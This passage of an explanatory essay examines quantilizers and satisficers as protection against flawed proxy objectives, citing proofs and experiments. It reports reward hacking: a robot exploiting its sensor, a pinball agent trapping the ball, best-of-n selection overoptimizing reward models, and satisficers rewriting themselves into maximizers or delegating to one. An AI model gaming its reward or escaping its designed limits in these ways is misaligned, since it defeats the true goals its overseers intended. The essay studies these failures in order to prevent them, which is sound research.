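A maximizer does very badly against this opponent. If γ assigns its chosen plan a probability of one in a million, the expected cost can be a million times *k*. If γ assigns the plan zero probability, the cost can be arbitrarily large, because it adds nothing to the average under γ. When plans vary continuously, each plan has zero probability, so any rule that settles on one plan can incur unlimited cost. Carey notes that this includes rules that pick the plan with the best weighted sum of score and closeness to γ. A comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* explains the intuition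 that true value might drop sharply at any one plan, but a random draw from many plans averages out these drops.

Planners can therefore limit the worst case only by capping the factor by which any probability rises. The second part of the proof shows that, under a cap of 1/*q*, a quantilizer gets the highest average score. A planner can raise the probability of the highest-scoring plan as far as the cap allows, then do the same with the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This produces the top slice. Any other rule under the same cap gives some probability to a lower-ranked plan while a higher-ranked one is still below its cap. Moving that probability to the higher-ranked plan would improve the average, or leave it unchanged if the scores are tied.

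In finance, conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives it as the minimum of *t* + (average excess over *t*)/α over all thresholds *t*. With proxy scores in place of losses and *q* in place of α, the same formula gives the quantilizer's average score. In the example of three plans with *q* = 0.1, the best threshold is 0.62. Only the rare plan, which has a probability of 2 percent, scores above this threshold, and it does so by 0.02. The formula gives 0.62 + (0.02 × 0.02)/0.1 = 0.624, which matches the table.

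Together, the two parts show that for any rule, some quantilizer has the same worst-case cost and at least as high an average score.

This also explains why a quantilizer does not discard the highest scores, where one might expect failures. Suppose it drew from the second-best 1 percent of plans instead of the best 1 percent. Each of those plans would still become 100 times as likely, so the opponent could do just as much damage, and the average score would be lower. Dropping the top scores makes sense only for planners who have evidence that failures are concentrated there, and the theorem assumes they have none.

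*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyzes a simpler rule, which is to draw *N* options from a base distribution and take the one with the highest score. No option becomes more than *N* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so drawing 100 gives the same protection as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The average score is slightly lower. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 draws averages about 0.990, and the quantilizer averages 0.995. In the paper's worst case, a bad option has the highest score, so the rule picks it whenever it is drawn.

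### How to choose *q*

A smaller *q* gives a higher average score but allows a higher hidden cost. *Embedded Agency* suggests starting from an acceptable level of risk. If the average hidden cost under γ is at most *k* and the planners will accept an expected hidden cost of *r*, they can set *q* = *k*/*r*. With *k* = 0.00005 and *r* = 0.005, *q* is 0.01.

Planners who have no particular *r* in mind could choose the *q* that guarantees the most true value. Suppose the scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top slice then runs from 1 − *q* to 1 and has an average score of 1 − *q*/2. The expected hidden cost is at most *k*/*q*, so the average true value is at least

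1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*.

This is highest when the gain in score from making *q* slightly smaller equals the added loss. Setting the derivative, −1/2 + *k*/*q*², to zero gives *q* = √(2*k*). If one plan in 20,000 were worthless despite a score close to 1, *k* would be 0.00005 and the best *q* would again be 0.01.

| *q* | Average score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
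| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.49995 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.9495 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.05 | 0.9495 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.49995 |

The best *q* depends on how much the scores vary. If they are spread evenly over a range of width *w*, the best *q* is √(2*k*/*w*). When *w* is 2*k* or less, the best *q* is 1, because the plans' scores are so similar that selecting among them isn't worth any risk.

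In practice, planners would have to guess *k*, and it is worse to guess too low than too high. Suppose they believe that *k* is 0.00005 and set *q* to 0.01, but *k* is really 0.005. Their guarantee falls to 0.495, whereas a *q* of 0.1 would have given 0.90. If they instead set *q* to 0.1 when 0.01 would have been best, the guarantee is 0.9495 rather than 0.99. Planners who are unsure should therefore choose a larger *q* than their best guess suggests.

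They might be tempted to lower *q* instead. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance seems to improve as one does this, while the risk grows until a possibly sudden failure. In the example with three plans, the average score rises with every reduction in *q*, so the scores alone would never give the planners a reason to stop. Maier and colleagues describe the same pattern for continuous distributions. If the proxy's errors have a heavy enough tail compared with true value, meaning that extreme errors are common enough, the average true value of the top slice falls as the slice narrows.

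*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* limits the search with a softer constraint than a hard cut-off. It keeps the agent's choices close to a base distribution, made up of the policies that would be best without any information from the proxy. A single number, which somebody still has to choose, sets the optimization pressure.

### What happens if the proxy also underrates some plans

So far we have assumed that the hidden cost is never negative, which means the proxy can overrate a plan but not underrate it. Carey drops this assumption. He treats true value as the proxy score plus a hidden part, which is negative for overrated plans and positive for underrated ones. The planners know only that the hidden part averages at least −*k* under γ.

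If the proxy never underrates a plan, the earlier guarantee holds and quantilizing is the best rule. If it can underrate a plan by up to *c*, quantilizing is still best, but the guarantee shrinks by a further *c* × (1 − *q*)/*q*, because hidden gains among the discarded plans can offset losses among those the quantilizer keeps. With *q* = 0.01, a gain of *c* on the 99 percent of plans it discards would offset an extra loss of 99 × *c* on the plans it keeps, leaving the average under γ unchanged.

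Even small hidden gains can therefore ruin the guarantee. In the example with evenly spread scores, a *c* of 0.01 lowers the guarantee from 0.99 to zero. The planners can recover most of it by choosing less aggressively, with a larger *q*. Carey doesn't work out the best *q* for this case, but the same method as before gives √(2(*k* + *c*)), which is about 0.14 here, and a guarantee of about 0.87.

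**Only losses are limited.** Suppose a plan can be worse than its score by at most *L*, while hidden gains have no limit. An opponent could then assign the full loss *L* to every plan in the top slice and offset it with an enormous gain on a plan that the quantilizer discards. The quantilizer is therefore guaranteed only its average score minus *L*. A maximizer also loses at most *L* but starts from a higher score, so its guarantee is better. Imitating γ is safe because its average loss, which counts all the hidden gains, is at most *k*.

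Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating γ. In the example with evenly spread scores, maximizing guarantees 0.7 if *L* is 0.3, and imitating γ guarantees about 0.5. If *L* is 0.8, maximizing guarantees 0.2, so imitation is better. When *L* is 0.3, quantilizing with *q* = 0.01 guarantees 0.695, slightly less than maximizing.

**Neither losses nor gains have a limit.** In this case, imitating γ is the only rule with any guarantee. Any other rule picks some plan more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose γ picks each of two plans half the time, and a planner picks the first 60 percent of the time. If the first has a hidden loss of a million and the second a hidden gain of a million, the average under γ is zero, but the planner loses 200,000 on average. That average loss grows without limit as the hidden loss and gain grow. A quantilizer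 has the same problem for every *q* below 1.

Decisions with astronomical stakes look most like this last case. The plans in γ could have complicated effects across everything the civilization can reach, and the proxy might miss both astronomically good and bad effects. A plan that seems ordinary might preserve the conditions for some great good that nobody has thought of. A rule that made such plans rarer would do harm that the proxy wouldn't measure.

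The reachable resources are finite, so on most views hidden gains must have some limit, but that limit could be as large as everything at stake, which is too large to help. In the example with evenly spread scores, the best *q* reaches 1 when *k* + *c* is 0.5. If the proxy might underrate a plan by half the top score, and nothing limits the losses, the planners would get the best guarantee by imitating γ and ignoring the proxy.

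This pessimistic result depends on Carey's assumption that the planners know only the net average of the hidden part, in which gains can cancel losses. If they instead know that the losses alone, counting every gain as zero, average at most *k* under γ, then a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*, however large the gains are. The limit of ε/*q* on the chance of failure also still holds, since it depends only on how probable the failure region is. A stockbroker could estimate average losses from records of past trades, but no such records exist for plans for a billion galaxies.

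## Is it enough to pick any plan that is good enough?

A satisficer's designers only have to specify a score that a plan must reach, rather than the base distribution and fraction *q* that a quantilizer needs. But many plans may reach that score, and the safety of the rule depends on how the satisficer picks among them.

### Satisficing to save effort

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticized the idea that people choose the best of all their options. To do that, they would have to know every option, its possible outcomes and the value of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that anyone manages this in complex situations. He proposed that people often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine the options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. A year later he called this satisficing.

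His main example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. To work out the best minimum price to accept, the seller would need nearly complete information about future offers. A seller without that information can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

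Settling for a good option can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon looked for a good move instead of the best one in two positions, and examined fewer than 100 of these sequences in each.

A civilization planning for the distant future has much less reason to save effort, because it would lose few of the reachable galaxies even during a very long search. It would need some other reason to settle for a plan that is good enough, such as distrust of the proxy.

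Simon's version would also be a poor precaution against a faulty proxy. He suggests that people raise their threshold (the "aspiration level") when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. That keeps a house seller realistic, but planners with vast computing power would find satisfactory plans easily, so they would keep raising the threshold until hardly any plan passed and would end up close to maximizing. To use satisficing as a safeguard, they would have to stop the threshold from rising.

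### Satisficing as a moral theory

Philosophers took up satisficing for a different reason. Consequentialism judges actions by how good their results are, and its usual form requires people to choose the action with the best results. In 1984 Michael Slote argued that an action could be right if its results were merely good enough. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing* illustrates the appeal of this view with charity. Giving away 50 percent of your income seems better than giving away 5 percent, but most people don't think morality requires it.

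In reply to Slote, Philip Pettit accepted satisficing as a way to save effort in searching. But he thought it irrational to choose the worse of two options when both are already available, since the qualities that make it good also make the other option better.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) makes a related objection, arguing that every version of the theory he formulates permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose an outcome worth 100 is good enough, and the outcome will be worth 150 if nobody interferes. Someone who intervenes to keep it at 100 still meets the threshold. By this standard, a ruler whose threshold was one flourishing galaxy could destroy all the others without doing anything wrong.

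Some satisficers reply that doing less than the best is permissible only when the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem. In *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), Richard Yetter Chappell instead argues that morality can demand only so much effort from a person, but that the person must do as much good as possible within that limit. On this view, the ruler who destroys galaxies acts wrongly, because leaving them alone would take no more effort.

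Chappell's later version requires people to do as much good as they can with whatever effort they make. Oddly, this means that someone who volunteers far more effort than morality demands acts wrongly if they use some of it inefficiently, even when the result is better than anyone could have required.

These objections concern what is right when people know which outcome is better. A planner who satisfices as a precaution doesn't know that, and accepts a lower score because the plan with the higher score might be worse. Bradley's objection applies to this planner only where the proxy is clearly reliable. For example, if two plans are the same except that one leaves a million galaxies empty for no benefit, choosing that one isn't cautious.

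The moral case for satisficing is also weak here, because people who have already set resources aside for welfare usually give up nothing more by choosing a better plan. Under Chappell's theory, they would therefore have to choose the plan with the highest true value if they could identify it, but they would not have to trust the proxy.

### When satisficing is the same as quantilizing

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. The two rules are identical if the satisficer draws plans at random from the base distribution γ and discards any below its threshold. If a fraction *p* of plans under γ pass, an accepted plan *a* has probability γ(*a*)/*p*, the same as under a quantilizer with *q* = *p*. The satisficer's chance of failure therefore has the same limit, ε/*q*.

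In the earlier example of ten equally likely plans, four plans pass a threshold of 65, so *q* is 0.4. The satisficer picks each of these four plans one time in four. It averages 85 if all the scores are accurate, and 60 if the top plan is really worth zero.

A quantilizer's designers choose *q* and let the scores determine the threshold, whereas a satisficer's designers choose the threshold and may not know *q*. If only one plan in a billion reaches the threshold, the satisficer has the same weak guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.000000001. The designers can estimate *q* by counting the draws needed to find a plan that passes, which average 1/*q*.

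Simon's procedure could also be made safer by limiting the number of draws, though he doesn't propose this. Suppose the planners draw at most 100 plans from γ and must pick one of them. However they change their threshold along the way, they have the same protection as if they took the best of 100 draws, because they can't pick a plan they haven't drawn.

Without random draws, there may be no such limit. Taking the first satisfactory plan is risky if a search program steers toward high scores, since the program may quickly find a plan that γ would almost never produce. That plan can then be nearly certain to be chosen.

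Taking the cheapest satisfactory plan can be even worse. Suppose the planners in Neth's example, whose proxy measures happiness but not beauty, accept any plan with at least 3 units of happiness. The cheapest such plan has no beauty at all, because beauty takes resources and adds nothing to the score. The table compares this plan with others, assuming for the random draw that every affordable combination is equally likely under γ:

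| Rule | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize happiness | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Cheapest plan with at least 3 units of happiness | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Random plan with at least 3 units of happiness (average) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Cheapest plan with at least 3 units of each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The satisfactory plan that uses the fewest resources does worse than maximizing, because both leave out beauty and this plan also produces less happiness. About 22 percent of the combinations possible with the available resources pass the threshold, so choosing at random among those that pass is quantilizing with *q* = 0.22.

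The last row uses another of Simon's ideas. When people care about several things that they can't easily compare, such as a job's salary and its climate, Simon suggests that they set a separate threshold for each. This stops a planner from trading away all of one good for another, but it requires a measure of every good, and any good that nobody has listed has no threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each good on a list might indirectly protect goods that are not on it. One commenter in a discussion of satisficing agents argued that a longer list makes an unlisted good more likely to be tied to a listed one, and so harder to destroy while still meeting every threshold. That seems plausible for human lives, in which health, friendship and pleasure tend to go together, but designers of new minds could separate them.

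### Can a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

A satisficer might also meet its threshold by handing the work to a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes does not. The expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge, unless others punish the agent for being one. If reaching the threshold takes a complicated strategy and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way to do so.

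A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally wants an expected score of at least 9 paperclips and is about to go on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. If she is still a satisficer in that round, she will take the 9, so her expected score before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would take the 10, which makes the expected score 9. Sally can therefore meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the show starts.

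Sally would not need to change if she could commit to a complete strategy in advance, because she could decide before the toss to refuse the 9 paperclips. But in this case, a maximizer would refuse them too.

Another proposal is to cap the score, so that 9 and 10 paperclips count the same. Sally then gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded score. It is less prone to strange gambles than an agent whose threshold applies to the expected score. Without the cap, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected score of 10, which passes a threshold of 9. With the cap, its expected score is almost zero.

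The capped agent has a different fault. Even when it is 99 percent sure that it has enough paperclips, it can improve its expected score by counting them again. A civilization with a capped welfare score might similarly use all its remaining galaxies to check that it had reached the cap.

A satisficer could also stay as it is and build a maximizer to do the work. The maximizer might then keep going after the satisficer's threshold was met. This is a serious problem for cosmic plans, because launching a program that maximizes the proxy could be the simplest plan to pass almost any threshold. Satisficers that choose the first acceptable plan, or the one that takes the least effort, would be especially likely to pick it.

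A quantilizer will seldom pick a plan that hands control to a maximizer if such plans are rare under γ, as MIRI's reply requires, but they must be rare compared with *q*. Suppose one plan in 1,000 under γ hands control to a maximizer, and one in 100 passes the threshold, so *q* is 1 in 100. If every plan with a maximizer passes, which is likely because maximizers are good at getting high scores, then one in ten accepted plans hands control to a maximizer. The planners would have to exclude such plans from γ or make them much rarer.

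### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, works on aspiration-based agents, which aim for a target score. An aspiration-based agent with a target of 65 tries to score 65 on average, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of 65 accepts a plan that scores 100.

In the example of ten plans, an agent could hit this target by choosing between the plans that score 60 and 70 with equal probability, and it would then never pick the flawed plan, which scores 100. But it could also hit the target by choosing between the plans that score 30 and 100, and it would then pick the flawed plan half the time. So a target alone does not limit the hidden harm. But because the agent has no reason to push the score higher, it can use separate safety criteria to choose among the ways of reaching the target. SatisfIA's designs include such criteria.

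A target can also make planning easier. A simple quantilizer would rank every complete policy, which soon becomes impossible because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent might face. An agent with a target for its expected score can decide one step at a time, because expected scores add up over time. For example, if a civilization wants a total of 65 and has produced 25 so far, it needs an expected 40 from the rest of its plan.

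To study how much value is lost when an agent pursues an imperfect objective, SatisfIA's researchers modeled an agent that shops for a household with a fixed budget. The household's true value is the sum of *c*ⱼ log *x*ⱼ over all goods, where *x*ⱼ is the amount of good *j* and *c*ⱼ is its weight. Each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, and having none of a good that matters is infinitely bad.

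The best policy is to spend on each good in proportion to its weight. An agent that maximizes with estimated weights *ĉ*ⱼ will spend in proportion to those instead. If *C* and *Ĉ* are the sums of the true and estimated weights, the loss is

*L* = Σ *c*ⱼ × log[(*c*ⱼ/*C*) / (*ĉ*ⱼ/*Ĉ*)].

Suppose happiness and beauty both have a true weight of 1, but the agent counts happiness nine times as heavily as beauty. It spends 90 percent of the budget on happiness, and the loss is about 1.02. This is as bad as losing 40 percent of the budget and dividing the rest correctly. If the agent counts happiness 99 times as heavily, the mistake is as bad as losing 80 percent of the budget. The loss grows without limit as the weight on beauty approaches zero.

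The researchers also estimated the average loss when the errors are random. They assumed that the true weights and the ratios of estimated to true weights follow independent log-normal distributions (their logarithms follow bell curves centered on zero). The average loss is then approximately *k* × (σ²/2) × exp(η²/2), where *k* is the number of goods, η is the spread of the logarithms of the true weights, and σ is the spread of the logarithms of the ratios. The approximation works best when *k* is large and both spreads are fairly small. Errors with σ = 0.5 are about as bad as losing 12 percent of the budget, and errors with σ = 1 are about as bad as losing 39 percent.

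Even so, maximizing a flawed score may be better than settling for a plan that is good enough. In simulations with σ = 1, where a typical weight is wrong by a factor of about 2.7, policies with higher scores had higher true value on average across the whole range. With σ = 3, where a typical weight is wrong by a factor of about 20, true value rose until roughly the 95th percentile and then fell sharply, so picking the policy at that percentile was better than picking the one with the highest score. The researchers think an agent who knew the size of its errors and corrected for them would avoid this decline.

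In a second model, the agent inferred a person's values from a slightly inaccurate ranking of 20 examples. The state it scored highest was actually among the worst fifth in about a quarter of the simulations, compared with a fifth for a random pick. With only 100 simulations, that difference could easily be chance. The top-scoring state was also among the best tenth about a quarter of the time, much more often than a random pick would be.

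### What should count as good enough?

The simplest threshold for a cosmic plan is an absolute amount of welfare, such as a certain number of flourishing lives. If the threshold is low, planners can meet it with a tiny share of the resources and may waste the rest. If it is high, it can commit them to a controversial assumption, such as that computers can feel. Plans with or without digital minds could meet a threshold of 10³⁰ flourishing lives. But 10⁴⁰ is far above Bostrom's estimate of how many biological humans the reachable stars could sustain, so every plan that met it would depend on digital minds.

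A threshold could instead require an improvement on today's world. Almost any successful plan for settling other galaxies would pass, so *q* would be close to 1 and the planners would be choosing almost at random from γ. The proxy could then do little damage or good. This kind of threshold works better as an additional condition on each good or group of people. For example, the planners could reject any plan that made life on Earth worse, whatever it achieved elsewhere.

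The planners could also require a plan to reach some share of the best attainable score, such as half. If the proxy is accurate and zero means an empty universe, this guarantees at least half the attainable value. But the planners must first estimate the best score, and they have most reason to doubt the proxy when scores are extreme. If the worthless hedonium plan among the ten scored 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 500. No other plan would reach it, so the satisficer would have to choose the hedonium.

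One remedy is to base the threshold on the 99th percentile of scores under γ rather than the maximum. A single plan with an absurd score then has almost no effect on the threshold unless γ gives that plan substantial weight. A satisficer that draws from the plans above this percentile is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

### Should planners aim for a good and resilient future?

The choice of threshold depends partly on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future. Such futures may be a tiny fraction of possible futures. A civilization that aims for one might miss because it has the wrong theory of welfare, or because of the threats and failed trades that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. Planners might then do better to aim for a future that is very good, easy to reach and unlikely to collapse.

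Simon noticed a similar instinct when he gave students and friends a problem in which some options could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose among the options he allowed, and instead tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

A planner could require a plan to pass thresholds on several proxies for welfare, such as pleasure, satisfied preferences and a list of goods. A future of happy people with friends and projects they value might pass all of them, while uniform hedonium would probably fail at least one. This helps only if the proxies are inaccurate for different plans. Simulated people who act happy and feel nothing could score highly on all three.

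The main argument against aiming for resilience is that it may give up nearly everything. On a linear view, a future with 5 percent of the best attainable value loses the other 95 percent, which could be the equivalent of 19 billion galaxies. Suppose planners can either secure a future worth 5 or try for the best one, worth 100, and get a future worth 1 if they fail. Trying has the higher expected value if the chance of success is more than about 4 percent. If failure meant a universe of suffering worth −100, the chance would have to be above 52.5 percent.

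Some people would turn down a small chance of the best future even if it had a higher expected value than a safer plan. But choosing the safer plan may not keep the best future open for later. The philosopher Gerald Gaus described cases in which the nearest improvement takes a society further from the ideal, so it must choose between them. For example, a civilization that filled its galaxy with comfortable human settlements might have to dismantle them to make room for something better, and the settlers could refuse.

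The two aims don't always conflict. Preventing a small group from seizing all the power seems to help with both, as does taking time to learn which minds can feel.

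## What have experiments with imperfect objectives shown?

Researchers have compared milder selection with maximizing in small simulated worlds, video games, language models and simulated robots. In each case they had a true score to check the proxy against. Milder selection usually did better, though sometimes only slightly, and the best strength of selection varied between tests.

### Choosing at random among high-reward states

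*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. A maximizer would stay in the shower, while a quantilizing robot would look for many ways to get a high reading and pick one at random.

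Their simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. This is the satisficer that draws at random, with a uniform base distribution over states.

The guarantee for this agent depends on three assumptions. First, at most a fraction *f* of the states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is wrong. Second, the agent can reach any state and stay there. Third, good states are common. For every *t*, at least a fraction 1 − *t* of the states have a true reward of *t* or more, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth have 0.9 or more.

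The agent therefore chooses from at least 1 − *t* of all states, and its chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *f*/(1 − *t*). Even if corrupt states are worth nothing, its average true reward is at least

*t* × (1 − *f*/(1 − *t*)).

The guarantee is highest when the threshold *t* is 1 − √*f*, where *f* is the fraction of states that are corrupt. Its value is then (1 − √*f*)². If 1 percent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9. At most one accepted state in ten is then corrupt, and the guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the same assumptions, a maximizer can lose nearly everything.

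The 0.81 figure is an average. In the worst case, the agent has a 10 percent chance of settling in a corrupt state and earning nothing from then on. The guarantee also depends heavily on good states being common. If only 2 percent of states were worth 0.9 or more, up to half that number could be corrupt, and the same formula would guarantee only 0.45.

In most real tasks an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies (rules for acting in every situation). Everitt and colleagues point out that drawing at random from the high-scoring policies may not help, because many of them could be different routes to the same corrupt state. Similarly, if most high-scoring plans for using cosmic resources relied on one mistaken theory of consciousness, a random draw would probably pick one that did. To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues group policies by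 the states that supply their reward. The resulting guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe the agent as unsuitable for practical use.

The experiment tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The quantilizer was compared with Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and with a softmax version that chooses better-looking actions more often but not always. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last row gives the calculated reward if each accepted tile were equally likely.

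| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, *t* = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, *t* = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, *t* = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Equal chance of each accepted tile | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers did better than the other agents in every grid, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent could end up on either a goal tile or the corrupt one. Under the theorem, the recommended threshold is *t* = 0.8 when one state in 25 is corrupt, with a guarantee of 0.64, but this requires at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, which none of the grids had. With one goal tile, the recommended threshold gave the worst result of the three thresholds.

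That result is odd, because all three thresholds accept the same tiles. The differences with one goal tile are too large to be chance, so they probably come from how the agents learned or how the researchers programmed them. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the differences. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing at random than for any particular threshold.

### Imitating the best human players

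Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. For each value of *q*, he trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction *q* of the recordings, ranked by the proxy. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a maximizer trained on the proxy by reinforcement learning.

| Task | Recordings | Proxy | True score | What the maximizer did |
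|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance moved | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of people, but those with larger values of *q* did not. On the other two tasks, imitation alone beat the maximizer and did somewhat better than the quantilizers, so selecting the best recordings added nothing. The paper's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines, which is true of the maximizer but not of imitation.

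Hopper shows how selection can help. In the human recordings, leaning forward went together with moving well, so the top 1 percent by lean were good examples to copy. The maximizer leaned further than people do and fell over, an example of extremal Goodhart.

Quantilizing should have worked best on Video Pinball, the only task where the proxy never underrates a strategy and Taylor's guarantee applies. It didn't, possibly because there was too little data. With *q* = 0.01, the network had about 38 recordings to imitate on Hopper but only about nine on Mountain Car and four on Video Pinball. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the distribution the theorem describes. He trained each quantilizer only five times, so small differences may be due to chance.

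Few direct tests of quantilization seem to have followed. According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, AI safety researchers have given the method little attention. Most of the later evidence concerns a similar rule that is already widely used.

### Taking the best of *n* samples

In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

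Best-of-*n* selection picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers from a language model. It can make an answer at most *n* times as likely, because an answer can win only if the model writes it at least once. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* has the same cap, and best-of-*n* is in effect a quantilizer with a gradual cut-off. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the change in likelihood. If a fraction *u* of answers score lower than a given answer, selection makes that answer *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. For *n* = 100, the top answer becomes 100 times as likely and one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, while one at the 95th percentile becomes less likely.

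In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as *n*, the number of candidate answers, grows. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on most of its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the smaller models to select answers. As *n* increased, the true score of the selected answers first rose and then fell.

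Gao and colleagues describe the curve with the formula *d* × (α − β*d*), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. *d*² is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original. For best-of-*n*, this divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They fitted the formula to tests with up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions for up to 60,000 samples were accurate.

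According to this formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when *d* is twice as large. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the score can decline very slowly as *n* increases. If it peaked at 100 samples, it would take about 5 million samples to erase the gain.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because ordinary random error would shrink gains without reversing them. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that a similar law fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

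### When the true score peaks

The value of *n* at the peak varies, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) link it to the amount of data used to train the proxy in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Selecting harder than the data can support brings no further gain and may do harm.

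For best-of-*n*, their two bounds imply that safely selecting from ten times as many samples requires 10 to 100 times as many comparisons. The benefit of extra data also shrinks quickly. If every comparison is relevant, increasing the number from 300,000 to 30 million raises the upper bound on the gain only from about 5.2 to 6.0 standard deviations of the true score. This theory assumes that true scores follow a bell curve, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed distributions.

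The pattern might not always be a single rise and fall. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true score, the average true score either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy are worth 1, those in the top 0.1 percent are also worth 1, and all others are worth nothing. The average true score is then about 0.40 for one sample, 0.60 for four, 0.10 for 100 and almost 1 for 10,000. For best-of-*n*, the theorem holds if true value changes direction only once as the proxy score increases. Planners could not assume that a rise or fall they had seen in the true score would continue.

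Some of the newest evidence comes from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulation, called the verifier, predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, either by adding noise to its predicted positions or by making its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The table shows how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule and how often it broke one.

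| Tasks | Verifier error | *n* | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Average of three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks | Arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm not responsive enough | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

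Overall, selecting with a faulty verifier was still better than not selecting. It produced about half the improvement in safe completion that an accurate verifier did, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations. Khattar and colleagues chose the examples in the last three rows because they show the effect strongly. The soda and banana results come from only ten attempts at each setting. On the human-safety tasks, the drop from 82 to 70 percent is six attempts out of 50, which could be chance.

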